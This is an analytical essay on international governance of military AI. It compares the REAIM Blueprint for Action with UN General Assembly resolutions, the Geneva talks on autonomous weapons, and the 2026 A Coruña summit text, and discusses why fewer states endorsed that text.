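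Critics who want binding law regard both weaknesses as typical of voluntary texts, but Article 36 is binding on more than 170 states, and apparently most of them do not carry it out. A treaty gives other governments a firmer basis for complaint, but if nobody checks compliance and many ministries lack the skills, states can ignore a binding duty almost as easily as a voluntary one. The Blueprint has the same two problems, and making it binding would not solve them.

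The Blueprint contains no prohibitions. Existing law already forbids attacks on civilians, and defenders of a general text can argue that AI is too varied for a list of banned products. The British ministry takes this line in its directive, where compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. The argument is convincing for AI as a whole, but less so for a practice such as striking a person solely because a program put them on a list, since governments could ban that in one sentence without defining AI.

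Defenders such as Harjani also reply that shared norms can come before law. Norms sometimes lead to laws, but they can also become a substitute for them, and two years is too short a time to tell which is happening.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Campaigners also worry that a broad, undemanding text may draw attention and diplomats away from binding rules on autonomous weapons, which states have long discussed in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The need for such rules has become more concrete. Cole and Wilkinson noted that in July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of a weapon killing civilians with no human involvement.

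The convention's members met for a week in November 2026 to decide how to continue. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. On 21 November the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without deciding that it would be binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

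Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might see the glass as half empty. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules (ICRC (2026)). The agreement still goes further than open-ended discussion, because the experts now have to produce a text by a set date.

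The Blueprint is a poor explanation for the weak outcome. Decisions under the convention need consensus, so a single government can block them. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the diluted wording to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and Russia has never taken part in REAIM. The voluntary route did not reduce support for a binding instrument either. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of one, 37 more than endorsed the Blueprint (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

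The Blueprint could make a treaty somewhat harder to reach, though nobody has measured this effect. A government that opposes a treaty can cite its endorsement of the Blueprint as proof that it takes the issue seriously, and small foreign ministries have few diplomats to divide between two sets of meetings.

The best argument for keeping both processes is that they cover different things. In the example, an officer approves every strike, so even a strong treaty in 2028 would probably not cover the system that recommended the bus as a target.

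## Did later UN resolutions and the 2026 summit keep the Blueprint's content?

Later UN resolutions and the 2026 summit kept much of the Blueprint's content, but not its wording on human control. The UN's first resolution on military AI repeats the Blueprint's warnings about conflict between states, and Pathways to Action, the text of the 2026 summit, turns several of the Blueprint's vague measures into concrete tasks. But Pathways to Action has no clause on nuclear weapons and does not mention human control over the use of force. It also has fewer supporters than the Blueprint, and the United States is not among them.

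### Resolution 79/239

South Korea and the Netherlands brought a draft resolution on military AI to the UN General Assembly in autumn 2024, after the Seoul summit. The Assembly's First Committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. North Korea and Russia voted against. The full Assembly adopted the text on 24 December 2024 as resolution 79/239, which, like the Blueprint, is not binding.

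The resolution lists an arms race, miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict, the same four dangers as paragraph 3 of the Blueprint. It also warns of proliferation to "non-State actors". Unlike the Blueprint's "irresponsible actors", that phrase excludes governments, so the resolution gives less support to export controls against states.

The *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024) also resembles the Blueprint in its passage on law. It affirms that the UN Charter, international humanitarian law and human rights law apply throughout the life cycle of military AI, and paragraph 7 of the Blueprint names the same three. The resolution says that international law applies to "matters governed by it", which is nearly circular. Like "as applicable" in the Blueprint, this wording lets governments go on disagreeing about human rights law in wartime.

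The resolution makes mostly procedural requests of states. It encourages them to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI at all levels, and it asked the UN Secretary-General to collect views and write a report. The Blueprint is vague, but a defence ministry would learn more from it about how to test a targeting system.

### The Secretary-General's report and resolution 80/58

The Secretary-General published the report (A/80/78) in June 2025. It was the Secretary-General's first on military AI, as a 2026 yearbook chapter by Palayer, Bruun and Vincent Boulanin noted. Much of its value lies in the national submissions, including those from Pakistan and Russia on human control. The Dutch delegation then proposed a three-day informal exchange in 2026 that would use the report as a shared baseline (Government of the Netherlands' *UNGA 1C80*).

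The General Assembly agreed to this in December 2025, when it adopted resolution 80/58 by 167 votes to 5 (United Nations). Russia again voted against it, as did the United States, which had supported the 2024 resolution (Klare). Vestner and Cleobury reported in *AI in the Military Domain* (Just Security, July 2026) that the US considered it a gross violation of national sovereignty for the UN to decide the future of AI.

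The United States also acted on this view at the UN Disarmament Commission, where it opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies early in 2026. The commission then met only informally to discuss its working methods. Paragraph 19 of the Blueprint, which the United States had endorsed under the previous administration, lists the commission among the forums complementary to REAIM.

Co-sponsoring a UN resolution is closer to endorsing the Blueprint than voting for one, because voting to schedule a meeting is easier than putting a country's name to a set of principles. Kayla Lee's *Two ROK-led resolutions simultaneously adopted at UNGA 1st committee* reports 64 co-sponsors, about as many as the 61 states that endorsed the Blueprint in Seoul, so the 167 votes do not mean that support had nearly tripled.

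### Three days in Geneva

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs held the exchange in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. It was open to companies, academics and campaigners as well as governments, but the United States did not attend. Thirteen sessions covered topics ranging from the meaning of "AI in the military domain" to nuclear, cyber, biological and chemical risks.

*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that many speakers worried that AI speeds up combat decisions and leaves less time for informed human judgement. The 2023 Call to Action had raised the problem of time, but the Blueprint dropped it. Participants heard about the Maven Smart System, which helped American forces identify targets in Iran between February and April. Many speakers also insisted that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

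The proposals included a binding ban on AI in targeting, a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, and information exchanges. Russia rejected anything binding. Participants agreed that more talks would be useful, but on little else.

In *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026) express disappointment with the official sessions of the first UN meeting devoted to military AI. Most delegations affirmed that human rights law applies, but few said what it would require of an army. Data was the clearest example. Military AI may draw on face-recognition results or on records of people's movements gathered by mass surveillance. Delegates treated such data as a technical input, although the authorities that collect it need a legal basis for doing so. Paragraph 17 of the Blueprint had called for further discussions on data, but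 the meeting largely passed over this legal question, the hardest part of the subject.

Joris and her co-authors work for human rights groups, so they would want more on human rights, but their complaint has substance. They accepted that a meeting run by a disarmament office would lean towards weapons and humanitarian law, especially as most of the invited speakers specialised in that law. A likely objection is that governments such as India's do not accept human rights obligations in armed conflict, so a text built on them would lose support. Joris and her colleagues' partial answer is that armies do much of their research, buying and data collection outside armed conflict, where the objection is much weaker.

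The other gap concerned companies. Most of the large technology firms that supply armed forces took no active part, and governments said little about regulating them. Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026) called for a moratorium on AI in the use of force, including decision-support systems, until international rules and safeguards exist. That would stop both armies in the earlier example from using their targeting software, whereas the Blueprint sets no condition for its use.

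### What the General Assembly did next

Most states in Geneva wanted a new and permanent UN process, according to Just Security. Many favoured an open-ended working group, a temporary UN body that every member state can join. China supported a new process and criticised the United States for weak oversight of its AI companies. Russia said it had no objection to a consensus-based dialogue that included all the major powers. It suggested the Disarmament Commission, which American opposition had just kept from meeting formally.

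The First Committee would meet in October, before the November conference that would decide the future of the talks on autonomous weapons. If the sponsors proposed a new process in October, it might duplicate those talks, but waiting for the conference's result would delay the process by a year.

On 30 October 2026 the First Committee approved a third Dutch and South Korean resolution, with 171 states in favour. Nguyen (2026) reported in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, an article on the South Korean government's website, that the resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. The name suggests something more regular than a single three-day meeting, but perhaps less than the working group many states had asked for. The committee's vote is a recommendation to the full Assembly, which normally votes on such drafts in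 December.

### The Global Commission's report

REAIM's expert body, the Global Commission, worked for 18 months and published its report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025, before the A Coruña summit. The Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, announced it at a UN Security Council debate chaired by South Korea (HCSS). Harjani had proposed that the endorsing states pay the commission to help carry out the Blueprint, but the commission closed after the report's release (HCSS).

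Harjani and Mei Ching Liu compared the report with the summit text in RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). By their reading, Pathways to Action reflects two of the commission's five core recommendations:

- base responsible military AI on ethical principles and international law
- adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility over a system's whole life

It leaves out the other three:

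- a binding agreement to keep human control over decisions to authorise nuclear use
- a permanent mechanism for dialogue
- a central network of experts to spread knowledge

Governments kept the two recommendations closest to what the Blueprint already said. The others would have cost money or limited the nuclear powers. Still, Pathways to Action mentions regional centres of excellence and directories of contacts, which are a looser version of the expert network. The UN's structured dialogue might also become the permanent forum in time.

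The commission's most visible contribution was the title of its report. Paragraph 9 of Pathways to Action invites states to take a "responsible by design" approach, which means applying the principles from the first planning stage instead of checking a finished product. At a UN event described in HCSS's *Responsible by Design*, Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR, who was also one of the commission's experts, said the idea sends the right message because responsibility has to be a deliberate choice. The approach lets an army's lawyers and testers influence a system before changing it becomes expensive.

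### What Pathways to Action made more specific

Pathways to Action has 28 numbered paragraphs. The first seven give background, and the other 21 are invitations to states, companies and others. Most of these begin with verbs such as "conduct", "maintain" and "ensure". Only two begin with "recognise" or "emphasise", compared with 14 of the Blueprint's 20 paragraphs.

| Subject | Blueprint for Action (2024) | Pathways to Action (2026) |
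|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Encourage effective procedures | Conduct reviews of weapons, means and methods that AI enables |
| Testing | Discuss rigorous protocols | Tie each system to the uses for which it has passed tests |
| Risk assessment | Mentioned in the preamble | Consider one before deployment and update it regularly |
| Training | Discuss programmes | Include a familiarisation phase before operational use |
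| Records | Have staff who can trace outputs | Keep audit trails and report incidents |
| Official in charge | None | Encourage a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer |
| Data | Discuss policies further | Protect data from compromise, poisoning and other manipulation |
| Confidence-building | Encourage measures | Share policies, explore visits, consider crisis communications |
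| Human role | Measures relating to human judgement and control over the use of force | Decision-support systems should support human judgement, not replace it |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Paragraph 5 | Nothing |

Several of these changes would have mattered in the earlier example, where Country B accepted a supplier's test report based on an unrealistic mix of vehicles. Paragraph 15 links a system to "defined use cases" for which it has passed tests, so B's officials would have had to ask whether use in their district was one of them. The audit trails in paragraph 18 would have helped investigators find out why the software recommended a bus as a target.

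The wording still lets a reluctant ministry avoid change. The phrase "we invite all stakeholders, as applicable" governs every paragraph from 8 onwards, so even "conduct legal reviews" is an invitation. The reviews should be consistent with a state's legal obligations and national laws, so a country that reviews only weapons, narrowly defined, can carry on as before. On data, REAIM moved from calling for discussion to calling for protection, but only against tampering. The paragraph does not address whether an army may lawfully collect the data or whether the data is of good quality.

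Unlike the Blueprint, Pathways to Action also mentions artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, and artificial superintelligence, which would exceed them. Paragraph 11 warns that rapid advances may outpace the methods for checking that a system is reliable and secure. This is a reasonable concern for a ministry that takes a year to approve software, but the text's only response is to call for anticipating such advances and improving the methods. The text also lists "loss of control" among the risks of military AI. This is closer to Cho's warning in Seoul about misalignment with human intent than anything in the Blueprint.

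### What it left out

The clause on human control over nuclear weapons is the most obvious loss. The rest of paragraph 5, on AI and the spread of weapons of mass destruction, is also gone. RSIS found the nuclear omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on their arsenals. It pointed to the votes on resolution 80/23, which no nuclear-armed state supported.

That explanation is an inference, and it doesn't entirely fit the evidence. Four nuclear-armed states accepted the clause in 2024, when it imposed nothing on them. France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan also endorsed the new text, and France and the United Kingdom had repeated their pledge on human control three months before the summit. A more likely explanation is that the dispute over resolution 80/23 had made the subject awkward. The summit text "notes" resolutions 79/239 and 80/58 but does not mention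 80/23, which the Assembly had adopted two months earlier. The organisers may also have thought the UN was now dealing with the subject. No government has published a reason.

The missing reference to human control over the use of force is harder to explain. Paragraph 12 says AI should support human judgement, but this applies only to decision-support systems. For weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, the text only lists considerations for deciding how far people should be involved. A government could work through the whole list and, without contradicting the text, conclude that nobody needs to control a particular strike.

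Pathways to Action also dropped other passages, with less notice. Of the Blueprint's four dangers between states, it keeps miscalculation and escalation but omits the arms race and the lower threshold for conflict. On this point, the UN resolution is closer to the Blueprint than REAIM's own sequel is. Pathways to Action also omits the list of five high-impact uses and does not mention electronic warfare or information operations. It leaves out the paragraph on keeping harmful systems from irresponsible actors while protecting fair access to civilian AI.

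### Why did fewer states endorse it?

When the summit closed on 5 February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present (41%) had endorsed its declaration, compared with 64% in Seoul. RSIS counted 40 endorsers by 26 February, and the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) had reached 45 by July. At least 16 of the Blueprint's 61 endorsers had therefore not endorsed the new text. It was the first REAIM text that neither the United States nor China endorsed.

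Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about where it would lead, had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements (Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026)). RSIS mentioned American interest in annexing Greenland, the war in Ukraine and the regulation of large technology companies. The list gives this explanation some support, because eight of NATO's 32 members are missing from it: the United States, Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia. All eight had endorsed the Call to Action in 2023.

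Poland and the three Baltic states border Russia and depend heavily on American protection, so they had reason to avoid both a text the United States had declined and limits on their own forces. But Finland and Norway also border Russia, and both endorsed the text.

Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which every government would be safer if all showed restraint but each fears being the only one to do so. Yasmin Afina, who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. If so, the text lost supporters partly because it addressed the main criticism of the Blueprint. The reasons may overlap, and the 10 endorsements after the summit suggest that some delegations only needed more time.

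Counting Türkiye and the South Caucasus as European, 31 of the remaining 45 states (69%) are European, compared with 61% of REAIM's first group in 2023. But the remaining group also includes Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal, and 14 of the 16 states known by name to have endorsed the Blueprint, all except the United States and Brunei.

### Have the summits run their course?

After A Coruña, it was unclear whether there would be another summit. RSIS thought that, after three outcome documents, a fourth meeting should focus on implementation rather than produce another document. In its account of the summit, UNIDIR (2026) described REAIM as "at an inflection point" and called for coherence as UN processes grew. Coherence matters in practice to small foreign ministries, where the same few diplomats may also have to follow UN working groups on cyber security, outer space and biological weapons.

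Russia criticised REAIM more harshly in Geneva, calling it "destructive" and accusing a narrow group of countries of imposing ready-made solutions on everyone else. The complaint has some basis, since the organisers had never invited Russia. But it describes events poorly, because the Netherlands and South Korea took their ideas to the one body where every country, including Russia, could vote on them.

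RSIS rejected the suggestion that the UN track had drawn support away from REAIM, since the same two governments lead both. The record up to 2025 supports this view. Warnings from the Seoul text appeared in a UN resolution within four months, and two more resolutions have followed. However, the UN took over mostly general language. It has not yet demanded any of the specific measures in Pathways to Action, and they would be hard to adopt in a process that required consensus. Just Security suggested offering the United States and Russia a consensus rule to persuade them to take part, but this would let either country block any result.

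The summits also still attract companies. In A Coruña, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched voluntary guidelines for firms that make military AI, and their collaborators included Microsoft and Hitachi America. Few large technology firms, by contrast, took an active part in Geneva. The United States can return to REAIM more easily than to a UN process, because it has not rejected the summits the way it has rejected a UN role.

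There is a reasonable case for keeping the summits if they are used to work out practical guidance with the people who build the systems. Another declaration with fewer signatories would add little. Kenya has since announced that it will host the fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027. Just Security suggested that the organisers start by giving countries of the global south better access to the companies and researchers developing the technology. That would also suit governments that buy such systems from abroad.
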